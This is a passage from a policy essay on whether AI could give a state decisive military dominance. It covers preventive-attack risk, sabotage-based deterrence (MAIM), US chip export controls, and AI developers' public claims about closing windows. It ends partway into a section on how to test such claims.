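Near-perfect missile defence would also push rivals towards other ways of delivering nuclear weapons. Fearon suggests they could smuggle small devices into the leader's cities, much as criminals smuggle drugs, or release underwater drones near its ports. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed torpedo with a very long range, apparently in part because it fears American missile defence.

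These countermeasures take time, and the defender may not have enough. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) uses the US Navy's Columbia-class submarine as an example. Construction of the first one began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and the navy plans to keep the class in service until late in the century. If AI greatly accelerates science, an adversary could find a weakness long before the navy can build a replacement. This is a serious objection to relying on new submarines, but a defender could move bombers, disperse launchers or deploy decoys much sooner. The attacker also needs time to build whatever its plan requires, unless the weakness is in software.

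A more general reply is that humans cannot foresee what a superintelligence would invent. Rendall and colleagues compare people speculating about whether it could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them. They argue that a threat is not necessarily improbable just because it is hard to imagine. Fearon answers that if we may attribute any ability to AI, no policy could protect us and discussion becomes pointless. However, he accepts that reliable mind control would overturn his argument.

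Rendall and colleagues are right that unknown inventions should keep the probability of dominance above zero. But a government that doesn't know how it would disarm its rival can't know whether a six-month lead would be enough to do so, or whether the opportunity would close next year. The possibility of unknown inventions is therefore a much stronger reason to worry about being behind than to gamble on a lead.

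AI could still bring smaller military gains. Fearon thinks that better targeting might help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan, and that a one-sided advantage in cyber operations could greatly strengthen a conventional attack for a short time. Either would be a real strategic window, but a government could easily mistake it for a chance at permanent dominance.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

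Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call their proposal mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. If one state makes an aggressive bid for dominance, its rivals sabotage the project, perhaps starting with covert interference in training runs and going as far as physical attacks on data centres. A state that expects sabotage has little reason to make the bid. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think this is already the default situation and want to make it more stable. They would also restrict the spread of advanced chips and keep the United States competitive.

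Mazarr doubts that MAIM's threat is credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He also sees no obvious point in a rival's progress at which to attack, and thinks intelligence about that progress would rarely be reliable enough to justify a war. He expects each side would watch the other with "an intensity verging on paranoia". He argues that nuclear deterrence was stable in the Cold War because neither side could gain from striking first, whereas MAIM depends on a constant threat to strike first.

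Delaney gives possible answers to some of these objections. A threat can deter without a precise trigger. NATO countries have no exact rule for when they will shoot down a Russian aircraft, for example, but Russia would probably send more if it were sure of going unpunished. An attacker could also start with small acts of sabotage to show what it won't tolerate, leaving time to negotiate. It might not need to destroy anything. If China claimed to have planted hidden code in American models, the United States might no longer trust them for military use.

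These answers make limited sabotage more plausible, but they do not solve the problem of false alarms. MAIM works only if governments believe that a rival's AI could dominate them. If they overestimate that danger, they will sabotage projects that do not pose it, and if they underestimate it, they will not carry out the threat of sabotage, which will then deter nobody. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that sabotage would probably slow AI progress rather than stop it, because better algorithms and chips would eventually let developers advance without huge data centres.

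MAIM also conflicts with the most common advice for preventing attacks. Delaney notes that its supporters might want data centres in remote places, so that sabotage would kill fewer people, and with security below the highest level, so that rivals could see what was happening and interfere by cyberattack. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) instead recommend making the AI industry more resilient and developing defences against a rival's AI-enabled weapons. Mazarr similarly proposes hardening and dispersing AI facilities.

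Resilience helps even if dominance turns out to be impossible. But construction would take years, and a rival that relied on being able to sabotage those facilities might see its own window closing, which would give it a reason to act before the work was finished.

### What leaders are likely to believe

Whether dominance is possible is a separate question from whether leaders will believe it is. Delaney lists nuclear deterrence as a reason to doubt that the United States could dominate China, but he still thinks China would probably expect to be disempowered if the United States alone had superintelligence. Patell and Guest think it is not at all clear that a decisive strategic advantage is possible, but they expect governments may still become more worried about one as AI improves.

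Others expect leaders to stay calm. Mazarr thinks AI will advance in many small, uneven steps, and that leaders on all sides will notice this and be less tempted to attack. Rendall and colleagues suggest that policymakers will probably dismiss superintelligence as science fiction while they have no experience of it. That would reduce the risk of preventive war but could also lead a government to miss a real danger.

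Leaders could come to believe in dominance without good evidence for several reasons. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than aircraft or missiles, so two governments may reach different conclusions about the balance of power. One government may also have secretly hacked the other's forces. According to Patell and Guest, Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, a private company, as an extension of American state power. Katzke and Futerman note that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". A Chinese official who doubts that such superiority is possible may still conclude that Americans intend to seek it.

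Beliefs about dominance also seem to affect what people want to do. In RAND's Two Moonshots exercise, participants who thought reaching AGI before a rival would bring an extra benefit favoured a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures. The exercise doesn't show that the belief caused the preference, since people who favour aggressive policies may also be more inclined to believe in first-mover advantages.

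Experts disagree about whether faster progress would reduce such misjudgements. In the collection that includes Fearon's chapter, Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger comes from a long period in which nobody knows how close a rival is to AGI, and that a faster, more open race could shorten that period. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argues that speed is itself dangerous because it makes companies and countries cut corners on safety and security. Kreps's proposal also depends heavily on openness, but states that think they are racing for dominance have strong reasons to keep secrets.

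### When a preventive attack is most likely

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) consider what might lead a state to attack over AI and conclude that war is unlikely in absolute terms. Clark, in *Import AI 430*, quotes the four variables they use to assess the risk.

How strong a reason a state has to act early depends partly on the shift in power it expects. The reason is much stronger if the shift would be large, sudden and lasting. If AI spreads slowly through economies and militaries, a state that falls behind has time to recover.

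How well an attack would work also matters. Destroying one data centre achieves little if the developer can continue elsewhere, so Burdette and Demelash recommend dispersed, hardened and redundant facilities.

Leaders also have to consider that attacking a nuclear power might start a general war, which could cause the destruction the attacker was trying to avoid.

Finally, it matters whether leaders think conflict is inevitable. Peace looks less valuable if they expect the rival to attack or make extreme demands once it is stronger, but they can tolerate even a large shift in power if they expect the rival to leave them alone.

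Burdette and Demelash find that an attack is most likely when leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and durable first-mover advantages. In a hypothetical example, leaders consider domination by a rival and nuclear war equally bad, and they attack if a strike would prevent more risk than it creates.

| Case | Chance AI is decisive | Chance rival would exploit it | Share of danger a strike removes | Risk removed | Risk of nuclear war from the strike | Attack? |
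|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting beliefs | 80% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 10% | Yes |
| AI seems less decisive | 30% | 50% | 50% | 7.5% | 10% | No |
| Data centres are hardened | 80% | 50% | 20% | 8% | 10% | No |
| Rival seems less hostile | 80% | 20% | 50% | 8% | 10% | No |
| Escalation seems likelier | 80% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 25% | No |

Changing any one variable in this example is enough to prevent the attack, which may help explain why the overall risk is low. The example also shows how a false belief could cause a war. If the true chance that AI is decisive is 10%, the strike in the top row removes only 2.5 percentage points of risk but adds 10 percentage points.

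Burdette and Demelash also find that states are more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one, and they keep this conclusion in a later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. One plausible reason is that a state with AGI knows what the technology can do and may be able to use it for sabotage, while a state without AGI would have to attack a powerful rival based on a forecast. If Burdette and Demelash are right, American officials should worry at least as much about their own temptation to attack a follower as about an attack from China.

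Katzke and Futerman are more worried about attacks on the leader. They start from the assumptions of people who want to race, namely that superintelligence would be decisive and that states understand this. On these assumptions, a rival would see an American project as a threat to its survival and would have to attack before the project succeeded. They think the United States could race without a significant risk of war only if the rival did not understand the danger, the project stayed secret, or the rival thought it could win the race.

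Their argument assumes that superintelligence would be decisive, but the danger they describe requires only that a rival believes it would be. The rival would have the same reason to attack even if that belief were wrong. It might also hope to keep the war limited by using cyberattacks or conventional weapons.

Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States starting a war with a nuclear power over data centres that look harmless. They think this could change if a rival's AI were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion, or if an AI race worsened a crisis over Taiwan. A mistaken fear of losing the ability to retaliate might do the most damage in such a crisis.

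### Showing restraint

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use a decisive advantage to threaten their survival. Any such promise faces two problems. The penalty for breaking it might seem large today but mean little to a country that AI had made vastly richer and stronger, and leaders who sincerely promise restraint may change their minds or leave office.

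Making a large sacrifice up front, a common way to show sincerity, would not help much. An aggressive government would make it just as willingly as a peaceful one, because it has even more to gain from avoiding an attack until it is strong enough to dominate. A public pledge is somewhat better because breaking it would damage the country's reputation, but a dominant country might not care about that.

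Patell and Guest therefore suggest combining several measures. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how their models should behave. Congress could require the president to consult it before a first strike, including a covert one. This would need careful wording, since a rule that applied only to operations involving troops or lasting more than a week might not cover a rapid attack by AI. The Pentagon could also stop using a waiver that lets it limit information about its most secret weapons programmes to a few senior members and staff of the congressional committees that oversee them.

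More speculatively, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. A dominant United States might take the chips back by force, but it would have to do so while attacking its main target.

To check these promises, rivals would need to confirm that a model would refuse to help with an attack, that nobody had retrained it, and that the United States had no secret models, none of which would be easy. New rules for secret weapons programmes might also alert rivals that such weapons were coming, although Patell and Guest think the benefits would probably outweigh that risk.

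Restraint can prevent a war without being fully convincing. A rival that already doubts American dominance needs only enough reassurance to make waiting look safer than attacking. In the example above, lowering the rival's estimate of American hostility from 50% to 20% is enough, even if the rival remains 80% sure that AI would be decisive.

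## What developers, governments and militaries have said and done about AI windows

A government can rarely see inside a rival's AI programme, so it has to judge it largely by what companies and officials say in public and what they then do. Dated statements also make it possible to check whether people who announce a closing window tend to be right.

| Date | Who | Window | Action urged | Since then |
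|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Sam Altman, OpenAI | China has already begun an AGI "Manhattan Project" | Billions in government funding | An intelligence official concluded it was a sales pitch |
| March 2021 | National Security Commission on AI | Be "AI-ready" by 2025 | Much more military AI spending, tighter controls on chip-making equipment | Spending requests more than doubled by 2024, and broad controls came in 2022 |
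| 2023 | Anthropic | The best models of 2025/26 will put their makers out of reach | Investment in Anthropic | Followers were still within months in late 2026 |
| November 2024 | U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission | No date | A government race to AGI | Private companies have led the effort |
| January 2025 | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Powerful AI in 2026–2027 | Stronger chip controls | Washington allowed more chip sales to China |
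| March 2025 | OpenAI | China wants to overtake by 2030 | Faster building, looser copyright rules | The White House adopted a plan to cut regulation and build faster |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | 2026 is probably the "breakaway opportunity" | Tighter chip controls, action against distillation | The lead was six or seven months in late 2026 |

It is too early to judge most of these claims, because some run to 2028 or 2030 and others depend on policies that the US government adopted only in part. But the record shows how the dates changed and what the people who gave them did in the meantime.

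### Anthropic's deadlines

Anthropic has been more specific than its competitors, which makes it easier to criticise. In a pitch to investors, it predicted that the makers of the best 2025/26 models would be too far ahead to catch. AIwire (2023), citing TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic was trying to raise $300 million at the time, at a valuation of $4.1 billion. The company built some of the best models of 2026, but OpenAI matched its jump in cyber skills within weeks, and Chinese companies stayed only months behind. The prediction was about later generations, so the leaders could still pull away in 2027, but there was little sign of it by the end of 2026.

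Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a more careful argument after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei (2025) denied that DeepSeek's success had weakened the case for keeping advanced chips from China. He expected AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" to need millions of chips and to arrive most likely in 2026 or 2027. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO says limiting China's access to AI chips is existentially important* reports that he was sure several American companies would have enough chips and saw China's supply as the open question. *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and export controls* quotes his view that if China did not have enough, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, "at least temporarily". Amadori and colleagues quote his suggestion that this temporary lead might become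 durable.

The window in that essay was one to three years long and would close when the AI arrived. In its May 2026 paper, Anthropic expected transformative AI to arrive by 2028. It thought people would very likely look back on 2026 as the "breakaway opportunity for American AI", and it urged Washington to act that year.

Jeffrey Ding, whose research on electricity suggests that militaries adopt new technologies slowly, replied in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He asked why the date had moved from 2026 to 2028, and joked that next year's paper would give the world until 2030. He says he has been hearing that AGI is two years away since he began working on AI governance in 2017. He thinks the deadline lets Anthropic use a state of emergency for its own purposes.

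Anthropic's date has moved less than Ding suggests. AI that arrives in late 2027 would fit both the essay and the paper. Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast coming changes* reports that in January 2026, between the two, Amodei wrote that powerful AI could be two years away. On these figures, the expected date slipped by at most a year in the 16 months between the essay and the paper, whereas a deadline that was always two years away would have slipped by all 16.

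A forecaster can honestly keep saying that AGI will probably arrive within two years, even as the years pass. Suppose they think AGI has a 29% chance of arriving in any given year. The chance that it arrives within two years is then about 50%, and it is still about 50% after a year without AGI. But if the 29% were correct, the chance of going nine years without AGI would be less than 5%, so people who had been saying this since 2017 should have become less confident by 2026, unless they had new evidence that AGI was getting closer. The chance of going 16 months without AGI is 63%, so the small slip in Amodei's forecast is hardly evidence against him.

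AI also progressed very quickly between the essay and the end of 2026, when two companies found that their models could discover weaknesses in widely used cryptography. This evidence made a forecast of 2026–2027, which still had a year to run, look much more plausible than it had in January 2025. Anthropic's paper is also less dogmatic than Ding claims. The company says only that a lead of 12 to 24 months "may be possible", calls estimates of the current lead uncertain, and rejects the idea of a finish line.

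One reader replied to Ding that he had not taken seriously the possibility of AI improving itself very quickly. Ding does address it briefly. He cites an OpenAI experiment in which three engineers built a software product without writing any code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up the AI's poor work, and they had to reorganise their jobs around it. Ding infers that whole economies and militaries would need much longer to adjust. That seems right about organisations, but an experiment with the models available at the time is weak evidence about how much supervision later models will need.

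The claim that the window is closing is the weaker part of Anthropic's argument. Anthropic cites an analysis in which the Chinese chipmaker Huawei produces 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. If China is falling further behind in chips, tighter controls might work just as well next year. Anthropic answers that Chinese companies are keeping up by smuggling chips, renting computers abroad and distilling American models, and that AI development is speeding up. The urgency therefore depends mostly on transformative AI arriving soon; if it arrives in 2036, 2026 was probably no more important for chip policy than the years around it.

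### Claims by other developers

The New Yorker reported that in 2017 Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an AGI Manhattan Project and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* retells the episode and includes one official's conclusion that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch". If OpenAI believed the claim, it would be a clear example of a false window, but the official evidently doubted that OpenAI did.

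In March 2025 OpenAI gave a different date, warning in a submission on the Trump administration's AI plan that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030" (Abiri, 2025, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*). This claim has a better basis, because the Chinese government announced in 2017 that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030. But having that goal doesn't mean China will achieve it, and OpenAI also used the threat to argue for policies it wanted. According to Transformer, the submission mentions China more than 30 times, including in requests for faster data centre construction and looser copyright rules on training data.

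Google's submission was vaguer. It described a global competition whose outcome would depend on policy decisions, but gave no date. The head of Google DeepMind has expressed a different worry, that no AI company could slow down alone without help from regulators, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. This worry is about what a company would lose by waiting, and it could be justified even if nobody could gain a lasting lead.

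Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has cited competition with China when discussing very different technologies. In 2018 he told the Senate that strict rules on facial recognition and similar technologies would leave Americans behind their Chinese competitors. Rendall and colleagues report that in August 2026 he stressed the importance of actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Such warnings have no date, so they can't be shown to be early or late. Anthropic deserves some credit for making claims that Ding could check.

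### Targets and deadlines in Washington

The National Security Commission on AI, which Congress created and former Google chief Eric Schmidt chaired, issued its final report in March 2021. It wanted the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to be "AI-ready" by 2025, with staff who understood the technology and computing systems that let them use it routinely. It warned that China could become the world's AI leader within a decade. Because 2025 was a target for preparation, the fact that China made no breakthrough that year does not show that the commission had imagined a threat.

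The US government followed the commission's advice only in part. The commission called for a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending, but the department's request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. In 2026, certifying a supplier and its AI model for military use could still take more than a year, according to The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, so the Pentagon missed the target by that measure.

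Later military deadlines were tighter. In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous drones and boats within 18 to 24 months to counter China's larger numbers. The programme reportedly had hundreds by the end of that period. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told the department to make the newest commercial models available within 30 days of their release. If certification still takes a year, the military will miss this deadline too, or will use models it has not properly tested. Fearon's doubts about how quickly an army can absorb AI apply here, because a deadline does not remove the work that causes the delay.

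The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission went furthest, proposing in 2024 a programme like the Manhattan Project "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, though it set no date. Two years later the American effort still relied mostly on private investment. Rendall and colleagues point out that neither country had imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, which is hard to reconcile with either side believing that the winner would soon rule the world.

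President Trump's statements combine confidence with urgency. In September 2026 he wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" but also insisted that the United States was ahead and would stay ahead. Anyone who believes the United States will stay ahead has no reason to worry about a closing window. His advisers have defined victory differently from the Biden administration. Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction, and David Sacks defined winning as a world that runs on American technology. By that definition, market share matters much more than being first to superintelligence.

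### Chip controls as a timed move

Export controls are the clearest case of a government acting to preserve an AI lead. In September 2022, Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, said that staying a couple of generations ahead in key technologies was no longer enough and that the United States needed as large a lead as possible. The next month, the administration restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

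Chow (2026) recalls in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that some experts once thought American technology was at least three years ahead of China's. The lead seemed to shrink to months with DeepSeek R1, and then to weeks in July 2026 with new models from Moonshot and Alibaba. The measured lag has changed much less. If the three-year figure referred to models, it was more than twice as long as any lag Epoch AI found from 2023 to 2025. The 2026 estimate of weeks was probably too short, and so was The Cipher Brief's figure of two to three months.

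People watching the AI gap underestimated China and then overestimated it within four years, and together these errors make the lead look as if it has collapsed. A government that thinks it has gone from three years ahead to three weeks ahead will feel that it is declining very fast, and in Levy's account of preventive war, fast decline is a strong motive to act. It would feel less pressure if it knew that its lead had been around seven months for most of that time.

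Whether the controls were well timed depends on when AI will matter most. Ding warns that they may push China to build an independent chip industry and reorganise supply chains so that later controls have no effect. Suppose the controls add ten months to the American lead for five years, then leave it five months shorter than it would have been without them. If the lead matters only when transformative AI arrives, the controls help on average if the chance of it arriving within those five years is more than one in three. A government that puts the chance at 60% would impose them. If the true chance is 20%, they would shorten its lead when transformative AI arrives by an average of two months.

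Anthropic disputes this downside of the controls, arguing that they did little to provoke China into pursuing its own chips. China launched its main programmes for chip independence years before the controls, and has spent enormous sums on them without catching up. This is a good reply, but it does not fully answer Ding, because Chinese chip buyers had less reason to support weak domestic suppliers while they could still buy the best American products.

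There is good evidence that the chip controls have slowed China down. According to IT Brief New Zealand, DeepSeek's chief executive has said that the company's problem was chip bans and had never been money. He would benefit from an end to the bans, but the large American advantage in computing power supports his claim. Anthropic notes that the people in China who call the controls futile are mainly officials and state media, who would also like them to end.

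The Trump administration has nevertheless loosened the controls. In July 2025 it published an AI plan with the slogan "Winning the Race" on its cover. That summer it decided to let Nvidia resume sales of its H20 chips to China. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) reports that this decision dismayed many national security experts. The administration later allowed sales of the more powerful H200 under conditions. Sacks argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to develop its own.

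Officials have thus used the race with China to justify both restricting chip sales and allowing them. They can disagree about chips without hypocrisy if one expects AGI in two years and another expects a 20-year contest for markets. Believing in a race is therefore not enough to settle chip policy. The word "race" obscures their disagreement about how long the contest will last and what the winner gets.

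### China's plans

China's leaders have also described AI as an opportunity they must seize. In its 2017 plan, the State Council called AI a "major strategic opportunity" and aimed to build a first-mover advantage. The Chinese military calls its own AI effort "intelligentization". In *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), the analyst Elsa Kania wrote that Chinese strategists hoped AI would change the character of war enough for China to overtake the United States instead of slowly copying its older strengths. Anthropic gives a similar summary and adds that the military already buys commercial systems, including DeepSeek models to coordinate groups of unmanned vehicles. At the party congress in October 2022, Xi Jinping called for faster development of unmanned and intelligent combat capabilities.

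China's civilian plans seem much less hurried. The AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive national strategy for AI, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. It aims to spread AI through industry and public services, and the government's most urgent goals are to strengthen the economy and cope with an ageing population. In the five-year plan of March 2026, the government promised only to "explore development paths" for general AI. China's top planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity. On that view, China may still want to catch up with its rival, but it has decades to do so.

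Transformer treats the Chinese government's actions as better evidence than its language. A state-led effort to build AGI would need to gather the country's scarce chips in a few places, and Beijing had made no concerted move to do so. The leading Chinese companies also spend far less than American ones. Zhipu AI raised about $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance, concludes that the story that China is racing to superintelligence comes almost entirely from people and organisations associated with the United States.

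This conclusion may be too strong. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all announced that they are pursuing AGI, and a government with a secret programme would not put it in a five-year plan, just as Stalin's government said nothing about its atomic bomb. But concentrating a large share of China's AI chips would be much harder to hide than a goal, so the absence of such a move is reasonable evidence that China was not sprinting towards AGI in early 2026. It is weaker evidence about 2027, because a government could change its mind faster than it could build the chips.

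American statements about an AI race may affect China's approach to AI. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published its AI plan, which opens by describing a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant remarked that this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules. One remark is weak evidence, but it fits Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's argument that racing makes rivals more likely to race.

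### Whether the claims changed any decisions

Some American decisions came before the reasons people later gave for them. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI safety on 20 January 2025, his first day in office and the day DeepSeek released R1. Sacks then said R1 had shown that Trump was right to revoke the order, because the race was so close. But Trump's party had promised the repeal during the 2024 campaign, so R1 can't have caused it.

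Warnings about losing to China have not always persuaded policymakers. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, and supporters warned that America would otherwise lose to China. The ban did not become law. A year earlier, opponents of a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI". The governor vetoed the bill, but his stated reason was that it covered only the largest and most expensive models.

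The 2022 chip controls are better evidence that beliefs can change timing. Sullivan announced the new goal before the government acted, and the action followed from that goal. According to Transformer, people worried about advanced AI helped to design the controls, although ChatGPT had not yet appeared and much of the administration became concerned about AGI only afterwards. In January 2025 Axios reported that every background conversation with Biden's senior officials came back to China. These conversations are weaker evidence than the private records historians have for Japan in 1941, since officials choose what to tell reporters. But these officials had imposed real costs on American chipmakers for more than two years, which they probably would not have done unless they believed what they were saying.

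A developer that believes a window is closing may still hold back a model, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. In April 2026 it gave the model only to selected users, who could look for weaknesses in their own software before attackers had similar tools. Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month with the model's help than in all of 2025. In late May, Anthropic still expected to take a few more weeks to bring models of this class to all its customers, according to Fortune's *Anthropic raises 65 billion at record 965 billion valuation* (2026). By then, OpenAI had been selling a comparable model for a month.

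In the same month that Anthropic urged Washington to hurry, it was holding back its best model. The two positions are compatible because Anthropic wanted to extend a national lead of many months and could use a few weeks of it for security. It also kept using the model internally, so the delay reduced its sales but probably did little to slow its research. Anthropic had a real window and used it, although Ding notes that many of Firefox's systems were already fairly secure.

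### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that in 2023 Anthropic committed to pausing the development and deployment of its models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before they reached the next level of danger. Anthropic dropped this commitment on 24 February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the measures it will take whatever others do from stronger measures that it recommends for the whole industry but will not promise to follow alone.

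Anthropic gave up the promise mainly because, it argued, if one developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. An executive told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic acknowledged in the policy that "this situation has not yet arisen", but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

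A company can sensibly plan for a likely danger before it happens. Anthropic also kept a conditional version of its promise, under which it will aim for the stricter standards if it can be confident that the other relevant developers are meeting them. The relaxed version of Tan's model suggests that a policy that depends on what rivals do is better than one that ignores them. But rivals can reason in the same way, and if every company prepares for the others to continue, each gives the others more reason to continue.

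Anthropic (2026) had reasons other than competition. In its announcement, the company explained that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, which made it hard to argue that the risk was low but did not prove that it was high. Longer laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished. The federal government had also made little progress on safety, and RAND considered the highest level of security currently impossible. A developer with no rivals would still have faced the testing problem, and perhaps the security problem.

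We don't know whether the change has affected the timing of any release. Anthropic had introduced the previous level of safeguards on its own and at reasonable cost, so the old promise had not yet become too burdensome to keep. Its staff were already using a version of Mythos Preview on the day the new policy took effect. This may be a coincidence, since Anthropic says it wanted to revise the policy before its models reached the higher danger levels. Still, the company loosened its commitments at about the time it had a much stronger model to apply them to. It had revised the policy three more times by the end of May.

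### Who gains from a closing window

Ó hÉigeartaigh and three colleagues traced how technology companies use the idea of a race with China, and Transformer bases much of its article on their work. Defence companies used the idea to argue for more military spending on AI. Alexandr Wang of Scale AI told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States, and his company won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. The chief executive of the data company Palantir says that either America or its adversaries will own AI, and the company won contracts worth up to $10 billion. Other companies have used the idea of a race mainly to resist regulation. Leopold Aschenbrenner started an investment fund soon after publishing his essays on the coming contest, which reportedly grew to more than $1.5 billion, mostly in energy, chips and data centres.

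The AI Now Institute, a critic of the industry, argues in *AI Arms Race 2.0* that the supposed arms race wins AI companies the patronage of their own government and perhaps of many others. Abiri calls the resulting policy the "Regulation Sacrifice", in which governments value every month of extra speed above any safety that oversight could provide. He argues that leads in AI disappear within months, so it makes no sense to give up lasting safeguards for them. His argument is sound if nothing decisive can happen in those months, but people who want to race believe that something decisive can.

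People's interests are a reason to check their claims, but not to reject them. We would expect someone who sincerely held Aschenbrenner's views to invest as his fund does. Both sides may also have money at stake, as in the American military services' dispute over Soviet missiles.

Cases in which people argue against their interests are more useful. Anthropic supports rules that would require AI companies to be more open about safety, although it could easily have used China as an excuse to oppose them, as Meta and OpenAI's allies have done. This makes its concern about China look more sincere. Its proposals on chips and distillation are less revealing, because they would mostly hurt its Chinese competitors. The timing of the May 2026 paper doesn't reveal Anthropic's motives either, since it would suit both a sincere advocate and a cynical one. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition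 with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* notes that the paper appeared during Trump's visit to China, while Congress was debating chip controls.

The critics have interests too. Ding's academic reputation rests partly on his theory that technologies spread slowly. Transformer discloses that its main funder, now called Coefficient Giving, also supported OpenAI and some of the research centres that shaped Biden's chip policy. This connection makes the article more credible, since it criticises organisations that share Transformer's funder.

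Ding's most troubling observation is that few experts seem willing to challenge Anthropic. Many of those who could do it better, he writes, including former Biden officials who shaped AI policy, now work for the company or hope to. If he is right, a mistaken estimate of the window could last longer because the people best able to correct it have a reason to stay silent. Chip controls at least have a rich opponent in Nvidia, which wants to sell to China and has called them misguided. Washington has listened to Nvidia far more than it listened to the Army and Navy about Soviet missiles.

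## How to tell a misperceived window from a real one

Several deadlines that AI developers have announced will pass by the end of 2028. If nothing decisive has happened by then, many people will conclude that the windows were false. If one country has pulled far ahead, they will conclude that the warnings were right, but they could be wrong in either case.

### Why outcomes do not settle it

A government can judge its chances correctly and still lose. Before Japan attacked Russia in 1904, its army put the chance of victory at about even and its navy expected to lose half its forces, according to *War and Misperception* (Jervis, 1988). Japan won, and Van Evera counts 1904 among the few windows that a state successfully exploited. If Japan had lost, he might well have listed the attack as a false window, even though the army's estimate would have been just as good.

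Jervis says we can judge a perception either by comparing it with what later turned out to be true or by asking how reasonable it was given the information available at the time. Robert Vansittart, a senior British diplomat, concluded soon after Hitler took power that Germany would rearm as fast as it could to overturn the existing order. He was right. He said he simply knew the Germans better, but it isn't clear that he had better evidence or reasoning than the military officials who disagreed with him.

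People find it hard to keep the two standards apart. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions on a scale from −3 to 3. In one case, a physician went ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. The students rated the decision an average of 0.85 if the patient survived and −0.05 if the patient died, although the physician had known the same facts in both versions. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the experiment with 692 people and found that the outcome had a clear effect on ratings, even among those who said that outcomes should not count.

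Knowing an outcome may also make it seem more predictable than it was. In an experiment reported in Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003, a reprint of a 1975 paper), students read about unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Students who had been told that a particular outcome occurred rated it 10.8 percentage points more likely, on average, than students who had not. This happened even when the reported outcome was false. The size of the effect is uncertain, since FORRT's replication database lists one successful replication and two failures in its entry *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*. But a historian who knows how Japan's war ended in 1945 should at least suspect that defeat looks more obvious now than it did in 1941.

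Windows that nobody used are even harder to judge, because there is no result to examine. Jervis thinks only a war can reveal the true military balance, and that a state's intentions may stay unknown even when historians can read all its records.

Acting on a perceived window can also destroy the evidence of whether it was real. Suppose a government sabotages a rival's data centre, and the system it feared never appears. The sabotage may have worked, or the rival may never have been close to building the system. A government that speeds up its own AI development because it expects a race may also start one, and then cite its rival's response as proof that it was right.

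Finally, it may be unclear what people believed. Jervis notes that public claims can differ from private views, and that some views form only after the decision.

Baron and Hershey describe two situations in which outcomes are still useful. If the decision-maker had information that we lack, a bad result is some evidence that the risks looked high beforehand. And in a series of similar decisions, the results show how likely each outcome is. A fair test of whether people overestimate windows therefore needs many claims about windows and a record of what people believed when they made them.

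### A test in five steps

The first step is to split each claim into parts that someone can check by a certain date. An invented example is a claim, made in January 2027, that the United States must tighten chip controls that year or lose its chance of a permanent lead over China.

| Belief | Measurable version | When we could check it |
|---|---|---|
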